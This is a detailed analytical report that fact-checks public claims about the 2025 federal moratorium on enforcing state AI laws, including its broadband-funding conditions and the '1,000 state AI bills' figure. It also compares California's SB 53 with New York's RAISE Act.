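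Every version of the proposed ban would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them. Many descriptions wrongly said that it covered passing laws. On 5 June Axios (2025) described the House text as a moratorium "on states passing AI legislation". The IAPP wrote of a ban on "enacting and enforcing" rules. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described a moratorium on "new state laws", even in a summary written after the provision had failed.

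The mistaken claim that Congress wanted to stop new state AI laws exaggerated the ban in one respect, because a legislature could still have passed a law in 2026 for the state to enforce once the moratorium ended. The claim also understated the ban's reach, since people who heard it might have assumed that existing laws were safe, when the ban would have suspended enforcement of those too.

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined 16 enacted state laws and said the House and Senate proposals would "likely" void six of them, including Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and an Illinois law on AI in hiring. "Void" was slightly too strong, since the laws would have stayed on the books, but Haykel was right that they were at risk.

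Haykel described the limits of the ban more carefully than many opponents did. He thought it unlikely to affect a California law on how state agencies use generative AI, because that law did not seem to regulate AI in interstate commerce. On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers warned in a letter that the ban would "wipe out" laws on government acquisition of technology, among others. That reading of the House-passed text was disputed for rules that a state sets for its own agencies.

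Supporters' descriptions of the exceptions were also open to dispute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing on 21 May that states would remain free to use ordinary laws against fraud and deception. The exception for generally applicable laws was clearly meant to allow this, but the list of conditions for an exemption was joined with "and". Read literally, the text required a law to meet all of them, so an ordinary fraud law would have been exempt only if its main purpose was also to help companies deploy AI. A court might well have rejected that result as absurd, because the exception for general laws would then have covered almost nothing. Obernolte's reading was the better one, but it was still disputed. The Blackburn-Cruz text replaced that "and" with "or".

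### Child-abuse images and deepfakes

The moratorium's effect on laws against AI-generated child-abuse images depended on the version. Under the House committee's text, a state could still have prosecuted people under a law that covered all such images, however they were made. A law aimed only at AI-generated images was more likely to be blocked, though its defenders could have argued that it regulated what people did with images, not the AI system that produced them. Haykel raised this distinction about a Wisconsin law on political advertisements. The claim that the committee's text would block laws against AI-generated child-abuse images was therefore a disputed reading.

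The same claim was false for criminal laws under the text the House passed. That text added an exception for any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty, so it could save part of a law. Virginia's 2025 law on synthetic content, for example, makes it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud or defamation and also lets victims sue. Prosecutions could have continued, but Haykel thought the right to sue might not survive. The exception did not protect the civil remedies in the election-deepfake laws of Arizona, Montana and Washington.

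The Senate text of 5 June left out the criminal exception, which reopened the question, and the Blackburn-Cruz text did not restore it. Few people seem to have noticed, although Haykel pointed out the omission within a day. Even Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was inconsistent about it. Her statement on the compromise, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, listed criminal laws against non-consensual intimate images among those at risk, but later described the threatened election laws as those "that do not impose criminal penalties", which implied an exception that existed only in the House-passed version.

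In an explanatory article for PolitiFact on 17 June, Tuquero (2025) correctly reported that the House text of the moratorium would stop states from enforcing AI laws. But she also wrote that the hundreds of bills filed by state lawmakers "wouldn't be possible for 10 years", which was false because legislatures could still have passed them.

Tuquero mentioned the exception for laws that make AI easier to buy and use, but not those for generally applicable laws and criminal penalties. In a section on legislation that could be affected, she noted that many pending bills aimed "to criminalize child pornography generated by AI". This implied that the ban threatened those bills, which was false for the House-passed text because the exception for criminal penalties covered them. Tuquero also described the Senate text, and whether that version threatened the bills was disputed. She listed the bill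 among her sources, so she could have checked the exceptions. Her Wisconsin example, a law requiring labels on political advertisements that use AI, was better because that law imposed civil liability.

### How much broadband money was at stake

The most complicated dispute was over which money a state could lose. BEAD had a budget of $42.45 billion, and Cruz's bill added $500 million for AI infrastructure, about 1.2% of that amount. In federal budgeting, to "obligate" money is to commit it legally to a recipient, and to "deobligate" it is to withdraw the commitment. The Commerce Department had already obligated the $42.45 billion to states and territories, but most of it had not been paid out, because states needed approval of their final plans before they could spend it on construction.

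The 5 June text put the whole BEAD program at risk, because the moratorium applied to all eligible states and Commerce could deobligate the grants of any state that broke it. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) explained this the next day. Cruz's summary also referred to "states collecting BEAD money" without limiting this to new money, according to *States that regulate AI will be cut out of $42B broadband fund*. Roll Call and Axios reported only the condition on the $500 million, which left out most of what a state could lose.

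Cruz then revised the bill and described it as an "optional $500 million state AI program" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. A state had to accept the pause "if-and only if" it chose to take some of the new money, his committee added, in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Three clauses of the 25 June text were relevant:

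1. Subsection (p) barred Commerce from obligating money "made available to carry out this section" for a state that did not comply.
2. Subsection (q) applied the pause to states for which Commerce obligated such money after the bill became law.
3. A new line in subsection (g) let Commerce deobligate "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity" that did not comply with the pause.

Cruz argued that the Commerce Department had already obligated the old money, so only the $500 million remained to be obligated, and a state that refused its share would never come under the pause. His office told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost, had confirmed this. The CBO's view was some evidence for Cruz's reading, but it would not have bound a court or the department.

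The deobligation clause was the main weakness in this argument. Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, explained why in *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The clause referred to "grant funds" without saying which ones, and it amended the rules for the whole program. A state that took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law could therefore also lose its old grant.

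Utah, for example, had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. If Utah had accepted $8 million of the new money, roughly an equal share among the 56 states and territories, and then enforced its disclosure law, Commerce could have withdrawn both sums, a total of $325 million.

Bullock and Arnold warned that the pause could reach even states that refused the new money. Commerce could already deobligate grants for reasons such as poor performance. If it did so and later obligated the same money again, the new obligation would bring the state under the pause.

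Cantwell went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, arguing that subsection (p) would immediately freeze the entire program because it also covered money obligated for a "subgrantee", such as an internet company that a state hires to lay cables. States had not yet obligated money to these companies. She also pointed to a clause requiring states to certify in their regular BEAD reports that they were complying with the pause, with no exception for states that had refused the $500 million. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made similar arguments in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), but more cautiously, writing that the language "could easily be read" that way.

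Cruz claimed that a state could avoid the pause by refusing the new money. This was a disputed reading of the 25 June text, supported by subsection (q) but not by the certification clause. Cantwell's claim that the bill imposed conditions on the full $42 billion was also disputed, and she was wrong to present it as certain. But if Cruz meant that states could lose only the $500 million, he was wrong about any state that accepted a share of that money.

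The parliamentarian reportedly told Cruz on 26 June to rewrite the provision. According to the Center for American Progress, the text released the next day fixed nearly every problem the center had raised about the old money. In the Blackburn-Cruz version, these changes limited subsections (p) and (q) to the new $500 million and added the words "if obligated any funds made available under" the new appropriation to the deobligation and certification clauses. A state that refused the new money would no longer have to certify anything, but one that took any of it could still lose both the new money and the old.

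By then Cruz's office was describing the text accurately. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), it maintained that states could lose existing grants only if they took the extra money. The popular version of Cruz's claim left out this risk to existing grants. Insurance Journal (2025) wrote that the revised bill would "only" keep states that regulate AI from using the new fund, and Goodwin later gave a similar account.

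Cantwell also changed her argument. She now warned that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the new money. No clause required states to take it, so she was predicting how Lutnick would use his existing powers. Lutnick had given her some reason for concern by writing that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". His description of the bill was false. No version set any standard for AI developers, and under a voluntary program, states that declined the money would have kept enforcing their own laws.

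The Institute for Law & AI was slower than the Center for American Progress to acknowledge the changes. On 29 June its lawyers wrote that the new text "has not addressed the issues" they had raised earlier. They were right about states that took new money, but a state that refused it might have come under the pause before the revision and no longer could. They had also publicly written that the deobligation clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a memo they drafted on 26 June, described this as the most likely reading but "not 100% certain".

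Their other argument received less attention. Subsection (q) allowed Commerce to withdraw money, but it also stated that a participating state may not enforce its AI laws. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court had let airlines obtain a court order against state officials under a similarly worded federal law. The lawyers concluded that AI companies could probably do the same. If so, a state could not have relied on a friendly Commerce Department to overlook its violations, because any company facing enforcement could have raised the pause in court.

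### The "undue or disproportionate burden" test

Blackburn wanted to protect laws on children's safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against the unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness, including in AI-generated content. The compromise exempted requirements under "a generally applicable law or regulation, such as" those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, "or a body of common law". To qualify, such a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

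At 9:55 that evening, the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis also titled *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). The lawyers first argued that because the comma separated the condition from the whole list, the condition probably applied to every item and not just to the last one, common law. They added that this reading made more practical sense, because common law was so general that it was unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, while a law written about AI could easily do so.

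They then applied the condition to the ELVIS Act. In their view, the Act was almost exclusively about AI systems and their output, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. That burden would be disproportionate, so the exemption would not protect the law that Blackburn most wanted to save. The bill did not define "undue" or "disproportionate", so companies would have had good reason to sue even if this reading was wrong.

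There were two serious replies. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, argued that the amendment only clarified an existing exemption, and predicted that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under other names. Haykel had suggested a more specific defence three weeks earlier. Because the ELVIS Act amended an older Tennessee statute on publicity rights, a court could consider that whole statute, which protects people against all kinds of unauthorised use. The law then looks generally applicable, and AI companies carry only part of its burden. A judge might also have hesitated to rule that an exemption naming "voice" and "likeness" did not cover the best-known state law on the subject.

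The claim that the compromise would not protect the ELVIS Act was therefore a disputed but strong reading. The lawyers themselves wrote of the "most likely outcome" and accepted that other readings were possible.

Other opponents described the burden wording less carefully. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a "catch-all clause" that "bars enforcement of any state law" placing such a burden on AI. This was false, because the wording limited an exemption and prohibited nothing by itself. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, said that states would have to prove that their laws caused no undue burden. The amendment did not specify who had to prove this, although courts often expect whoever relies on an exemption to prove that it applies.

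Cantwell claimed that the compromise would affect "thousands of pending lawsuits" against social media companies, including those brought by parents. This was plausible for lawsuits by state attorneys general, because many state laws on addictive feeds regulate the algorithms behind them. It was unclear whether the claim held for private lawsuits, because the text barred states and local governments from enforcing laws, and a court hearing a private lawsuit might not count as the state "enforcing" one. Her prediction about robocall laws also depended on automatic dialers counting as artificial intelligence.

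### Greene, Blackburn and the vote

On 3 June, twelve days after voting for the House bill, the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had not known it contained the moratorium. She wrote on X that the provision, on pages 278 and 279, "strips states of the right to make laws or regulate AI for 10 years" (Washington Examiner, 2025). She called this a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no if she had known.

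Greene made the common mistake of saying the moratorium would stop states from making AI laws, when it would have stopped them from enforcing those laws. She cited the correct pages but left out page 280, which contained the exception for criminal penalties. Several Democrats told her, some of them swearing, that reading bills was her job. The moratorium had been public since 11 May, eleven days before the House vote, although its wording changed near the end of that period.

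Greene's vote mattered because the House had passed the package by a single vote. If she had voted no and nobody else had changed sides, it would have failed 214 to 215. She also promised to vote against the package if the Senate returned it with the moratorium still in it. Republican leaders might have found another vote, but keeping the moratorium now put the whole package at risk.

The margin in the Senate was also small. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and three of them, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, had publicly opposed the moratorium. If all 47 Democrats and independents voted to remove it, those three would have produced a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. A fourth Republican vote would have been enough to remove it. Winning over Blackburn would have left Cruz with two known Republican opponents.

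The deal lasted about a day. Late on 30 June Blackburn said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to CFO Dive. She thanked Cruz for trying, but argued that technology companies could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" while Congress had still not passed federal privacy and online safety laws. She then joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the provision.

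The Senate voted in the early hours of 1 July, in a session that had begun the day before. The Congressional Record (2025) lists Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium as number 2814 and the result as 99 to 1. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that Cruz voted for the amendment. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many senators disliked the moratorium. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and the moratorium was likely to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it and be blamed later. The package passed hours afterwards, only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie.

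### How much the close reading mattered

Most of the opposition did not depend on the details of the text, so an accurate description of every clause would not have resolved it. Blackburn had objected in May that Congress should not suspend state laws before it had passed federal ones. Forty state attorneys general and the 260 state lawmakers opposed the moratorium for similar reasons, and Greene objected on the grounds of states' rights. Both Republicans and Democrats raised these objections, and the majorities were so narrow that a few Republicans were enough to endanger the provision.

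Close reading of the bill probably had some effect on the broadband clauses. Cantwell, the Center for American Progress and others had identified the words that put the old grants at risk, and the rewritten text applied those words only to the new money. The parliamentarian may have found the problem independently, since checking such provisions is her job. Either way, the correction was a response to the clauses' wording and came within days.

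The effect on Blackburn is harder to judge. Cantwell's office circulated the argument about the comma and the ELVIS Act in material published by the Senate Commerce Committee, and Blackburn withdrew about a day after the lawyers posted it. Her complaint that the wording failed the people who most needed protection fits the lawyers' analysis, but it also fits the arguments of child-safety and consumer groups, which were partly based on the same clause. She did not mention the burden test in her public statement.

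If Blackburn had objected only to the burden test, she could have asked Cruz to delete it or limit it to common law, a change of a few words. Instead she voted to remove the entire provision. The analysis probably made the compromise harder for her to defend in Tennessee, but abandoning it altogether was closer to her position in May that federal protections should come first. Supporters of preemption were still trying to draft a version that could pass in 2026.

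## The claim that states had proposed 1,000 AI bills

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium often justified it by pointing out that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in one year. The count was accurate, but it came from lists that included almost any bill related to AI, including bills to fund research grants, set up study groups or protect the industry from regulation. Many people who repeated the number presented it as a count of new rules for AI companies.

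### How the number reached the White House

The figure has two main sources. MultiState, a company that follows state legislation for its clients, counted 1,208 bills for 2025 in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents the legislatures, listed 1,033. The accounting firm KPMG (2025) credited its "more than 1,000 bills" to MultiState. *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order*, a guide from the law firm Sidley, cites NCSL and notes that other groups counted fewer.

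Frazier and Thierer (2025) brought the number into the federal debate on 9 May 2025, two days before the House committee's text appeared. *1,000 AI Bills* urged Congress to override state AI laws. Their total included some federal bills, though they said the vast majority were from the states. They conceded that not all of the bills would pass, and they praised some kinds, including those proposing studies of how government uses AI.

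Other writers dropped these qualifications. In July, Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) described "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills" as a "legislative tsunami". Calling them all regulatory was false, because the lists included many bills that regulated nothing. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* was more careful, saying that only "some" of the 1,000 proposals would impose significant costs on developers and businesses in other states.

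By November, a draft executive order referred to "over 1,000 AI bills that threaten to undermine" America's culture of innovation, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* that President Trump signed the final order on 11 December without that sentence. The argument in the signed text, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is instead that state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

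*President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the order, repeated the number the same day. It said that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 bills, "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". The claim that introducing these bills created a patchwork was false, because a bill creates no rules until it passes. At the signing, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "over 1,000 bills going through state legislatures to regulate AI", and added that more than 100 had already passed.

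News From The States reported Sacks's figure as more than 1,000 "pending" bills, which was almost certainly wrong by then. Of MultiState's 1,208 bills, 145 became law, leaving 1,063. More than 1,000 could still be pending only if 62 or fewer had failed. But all except seven legislatures had finished for the year by 21 November, and in 21 states lawmakers must reintroduce any bill that did not pass in the first year of a two-year session. Texas, which had one of the highest totals, would not hold another regular session until 2027.

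In March 2026 the White House followed the order with a four-page framework. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes it as a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress. The framework called for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Around that time Sacks was citing 1,200 bills and describing "fifty states going in fifty different directions".

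### What counts as an AI bill

MultiState openly explains that its list covers the combined interests of hundreds of clients. The list therefore includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, task forces and money for AI education, as well as "right to compute" bills, which limit the government's power to restrict computing. MultiState presents the total as a sign of policymakers' interest and warns that fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject usually become law.

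Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, used a stricter filter in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. They searched for phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and "deep fake", then removed budget bills and those that mentioned the less central phrases only in passing. They excluded, for example, an Arizona bill on pornography that mentioned facial recognition once. They still found 1,564 state bills between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, so the surge in legislation was not just due to loose counting. But roughly 30% of their full sample, which also included federal bills, focused on setting up task forces.

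Keyword searches for AI bills need care because some search terms also turn up in unrelated legislation. The University of Denver's tracker, DU-CAID, tested its search terms on about 650 hand-sorted bills and dropped 36 terms for this reason, including "data", "bias" and "temperature".

Other groups keep much shorter lists. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, found 210 bills that could affect private companies. It left out bills on criminal law, elections and housing, and bills that mention AI only in passing, but kept rules for government agencies that would also affect the agencies' suppliers. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counted 260 using a Brookings database, which includes bills on election deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has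 the shortest list because it tracks only bills that apply across many industries. According to its *US state AI legislation*, this leaves out "many impactful sectoral bills", such as those on hiring.

| Source of the 2025 count | Scope | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,208 | 145 |
| Vanderbilt University, to 11 August | AI bills found in legislative records | 1,065 | 219 |
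| NCSL | AI-related bills | 1,033 | About 100, an NCSL official said, according to PYMNTS |
| Dawson and colleagues, to 27 June | AI-related measures | 260 | 22 |
| Gluck and colleagues, to September | Bills that could affect private companies | 210 | 11, with 9 more awaiting governors |
| IAPP, to July | Cross-industry rules for private organisations | 56 | 6 |

The three longest lists have similar totals but cannot all contain the same bills, since Vanderbilt's included 219 laws by August and MultiState's included only 145 by the end of the year.

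### From 1,000 bills to the laws that bind developers

During the moratorium debate, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the bills and other people's analyses of them. In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, he estimated that about 40% were not really about AI, which would leave 600 of 1,000, and that about 90% of those placed no specific requirements on AI developers, which would leave 60. He noted that roughly 80% of state bills fail. At that rate, about 12 of the 60 would become law. For developers of the most advanced models, Adler doubted that more than 40 or so proposals a year mattered.

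Adler concluded that the claim of 1,000 AI bills "doesn't hold up". This conclusion is too harsh on the count itself, because a bill on self-driving cars does meet MultiState's published definition for its list. Dean Ball, who had worked on technology policy in Trump's White House, called the figure "factually accurate" in *What's up with the States?*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, but wrote that only "several dozen" of the bills were substantively regulatory. Ball was an early critic of state AI bills, which makes his agreement with Adler on the rough size of the problem somewhat more credible.

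In September, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, published its own check, *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025). It used Vanderbilt's database to show that 219 of 1,065 bills, or 21%, had become law, and that 62% of those laws came from states Trump had won. It also presented IAPP's tracker, which had 56 bills and 6 laws, as a list of the bills that "proponents of deregulation fear". That list was incomplete, because critics such as Ball also feared bills aimed at one industry. IAPP's six laws also shouldn't be counted as 6 of Vanderbilt's 1,065 bills, because they came from a different sample.

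Winters and Weiland also wrote that the other 846 bills had stalled, failed or been vetoed. This was false because some were still alive, such as New York's RAISE Act, which had passed both houses and was waiting for the governor's decision. They were correct that 1,000 bills make up only 0.4% of the roughly 250,000 that states consider in a year, but that share doesn't measure what the bills would cost.

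Gluck and colleagues ran a more direct test in the supplement to the Future of Privacy Forum's report. They sorted NCSL's list and found 295 bills that would impose obligations on industry and 685 that would not, which leaves 53 of the 1,033 bills unaccounted for. Depending on what those 53 contained, the share with industry obligations was between 29% and 34%. That is far more than Adler's 60 in 1,000, mainly because their count includes duties on hospitals, employers and other businesses that use AI.

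MultiState's analysis is the best source for tracking bills into law because all its figures come from one list. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) covers the year up to 21 November.

| What one counts | Number | Per 1,000 bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,136 | 1,000 |
| Bills that became law | 136 | 120 |
| Laws with mandates on private developers or users of AI | 26 | 23 |
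| Laws that MultiState groups as developer mandates | 10 | 9 |
| Broad developer mandates | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The fall from 1,136 to 136 is slightly exaggerated, because MultiState counted New York's paired bills separately when legislators introduced them but as one law when they passed. Some of the ten developer laws are also very narrow. An Oregon law, for example, bars anything other than a human from using certain nursing titles. By the end of the year, the number of laws with private-sector mandates had risen to 28 out of 144, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, whose count now included the RAISE Act. Another 67 of the 144 dealt with deepfakes.

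About 30% of the proposed bills on NCSL's list would have imposed obligations on industry. Applying that percentage to the 136 laws on MultiState's list gives 41 laws, but MultiState counted 26. The two groups may have defined obligations differently, or bills that regulate businesses may be less likely to pass than bills against deepfakes.

Hayden (2026) examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, published in April 2026 by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Of these laws, 33 (12%) contained rules specifically for developers or deployers (businesses and others that use AI systems), and only 12 states had passed such laws. The largest categories were government use and task forces, with 85 laws, and deepfakes, with 82, although the categories overlap.

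MultiState counted 26 laws from 13 states in 2025 alone, so Hayden must have used a narrower test. He was also wrong to say that those 26 laws "directly regulated AI companies", because 16 of them imposed mandates on deployers, including health insurers and a food delivery platform. He dismissed the idea of a patchwork of "1,200" laws, but Sacks had been talking about bills.

### The case for taking the number seriously

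Defenders of the figure can accept all of these corrections, because counting bills is still a reasonable way to measure how much legislators want to act, and a failed bill often returns the following year. In *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) took the volume as a sign that AI had become a question of governance as well as technology. According to Ball, Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination had inspired bills in nearly 20 states by early 2025. A company that ignored those bills until they passed would have had little chance to influence them.

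Complying with even a handful of laws can also be expensive. Frazier and Thierer argued that if even a few states required yearly audits like those in an early RAISE Act draft, developers would need different auditors applying different standards. They added that states could interpret terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk" differently, and that small companies would struggle most with the cost. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

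These were forecasts, and some depended on wording that lawmakers later changed. According to Ball, the legislature passed the RAISE Act without the audit requirement. Texas also cut back a broad AI bill before passing it. *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation* acknowledged this but argued that the state proposals as a whole would do more harm than good. Defenders of the forecasts could reply that these bills improved partly because people had warned about them.

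Their best argument is about laws that look narrow. Illinois restricts therapy services, including those offered through AI, to licensed professionals, and it defines therapy to include services designed to "improve" someone's mental health. Ball asked what a general chatbot should do when a lonely user wants help feeling better. Its developer cannot easily tell which conversations count as therapy, so a rule for one profession may affect a product that millions of people use for other things. Gluck and colleagues likewise thought the law might require developers to add safeguards to general-purpose models. Adler's estimate and IAPP's tracker could both miss burdens of this kind.

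The totals also kept rising. By March 2026, MultiState had counted 1,561 bills in 45 states for that year alone, according to Longterm Wiki. Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* put the number of bills specifically about chatbots at nearly 100 and described an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape".

### Whether the laws conflict

The number of bills cannot show whether state laws conflict. Ten identical state laws would add ten to the count but create little extra work for a company. Legislators copy one another, and Frazier and Thierer mention a group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write a uniform law on AI discrimination. In 2025 most states passed no law that MultiState classed as a mandate on private developers or deployers, so the executive order was wrong to claim that state regulation "by definition" produces 50 different regimes.

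Laws can also differ without contradicting each other. *US States Move Forward With AI Laws* warned that one model might need a bias audit in Colorado, watermarks in California and incident reports in New York. A company could meet all three requirements, though doing so would cost money. According to MultiState's summary of chatbot laws, Maine requires disclosure when customers might think they are talking to a person. New York requires disclosure and a plan for users who mention self-harm. California requires both, as well as a reminder to minors every three hours to take a break. A company that followed California's rules everywhere would already meet most of the other two states' requirements.

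Comparing Utah's and Illinois's laws on therapy chatbots gives good evidence of a patchwork. Utah lets companies offer these chatbots if they disclose that the chatbot is not human and follow limits on advertising and data sharing, while Illinois bars AI from communicating with therapy clients. A company can obey both laws only by selling different products in the two states or staying out of Illinois.

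Adler had asked critics to name such contradictions instead of implying them through the number of bills. Hayden made the opposite mistake by inferring a national "consensus" from laws on similar subjects. Utah and Illinois were both worried about AI therapy but chose incompatible rules. The differences looked smaller among bills covering the most advanced models. Ball compared California's SB 53 with the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025 and found that they mostly matched, apart from the California bill's audits and its plan for public computing.

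## State bills after SB 1047: SB 53, the RAISE Act and AB 1064

Three state bills from 2025 help test whether debate became more accurate after sponsors had seen the fight over SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, a much narrower successor to SB 1047, and Governor Newsom signed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed in negotiations. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill on companion chatbots for children. Opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act made fewer false claims about clauses than opponents of SB 1047 had, partly because their advertisements mentioned almost no clauses.

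### SB 53

SB 53 sets rules for two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB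 53* (2025), an official analysis dated 11 September, sets out these rules.

Wiener had already narrowed SB 53 by then. He dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to change who was covered. The bill also had no shutdown duty and no state standard for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release, so the 2024 claims about kill switches and guarantees no longer matched any clause.

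The committee's analysis quotes the main objections, which came from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. The groups thanked Wiener for his changes and asked for more. They incorrectly wrote that the bill covered models above the computing threshold "only if those models are developed by entities with at least $500m" in revenue. A startup with $50 million in revenue that trained such a model would also have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but these duties would have little force because the bill's fines apply only to large developers. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, a news article sympathetic to regulation, made the same mistake and corrected it on 9 October.

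The criticism behind the error was reasonable. Newsom's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build risky models. But the argument was awkward for the Chamber after its 2024 poll about fines on small startups.

The letter also misdescribed two smaller provisions:

- It objected to sending the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months. The bill let each developer specify "another reasonable schedule", so the claim that it imposed this timetable was false.
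- It objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". That figure was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was, so this was also false. The groups were right that a missing document could lead to a fine and that companies had no period in which to correct a mistake first. For the smallest company in the upper tier, the maximum would be 0.2% of annual revenue.

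Their argument about whistleblowers was a disputed reading. They wrote that existing law already covered employees who report AI dangers, but noted that most of this protection is tied to illegal conduct. An employee who reported a dangerous but lawful release might therefore have had no protection, which was the gap the expert group had identified.

Wiener described SB 53 more carefully than he had described SB 1047. His statement in the analysis listed the framework, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing, all of which were in the text. He wrote loosely that "covered developers" had to publish a framework, when only large developers had to, and he didn't mention the fines.

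Other supporters were less exact. The committee wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain" how they manage risks, although it noted in its own analysis that developers could be fined for not following their frameworks. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025) called the law "carefully designed to enhance online safety". "Online safety" usually refers to harmful content and the treatment of children, and SB 53 deals with neither.

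The committee also compared SB 53 with New York's bill and said that New York's included whistleblower protections, but the text the New York legislature had passed three months earlier contains none. The committee's footnote links to amendment A of the bill, while the legislature had passed amendment B, so the statement was probably true of another version.

### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

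Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the text that passed in June 2025. Its most important sentence prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 1047 contained a similar prohibition.

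Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Legislators won back some stricter terms, and she signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the June text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover but still lets each company set its own risk thresholds.

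| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
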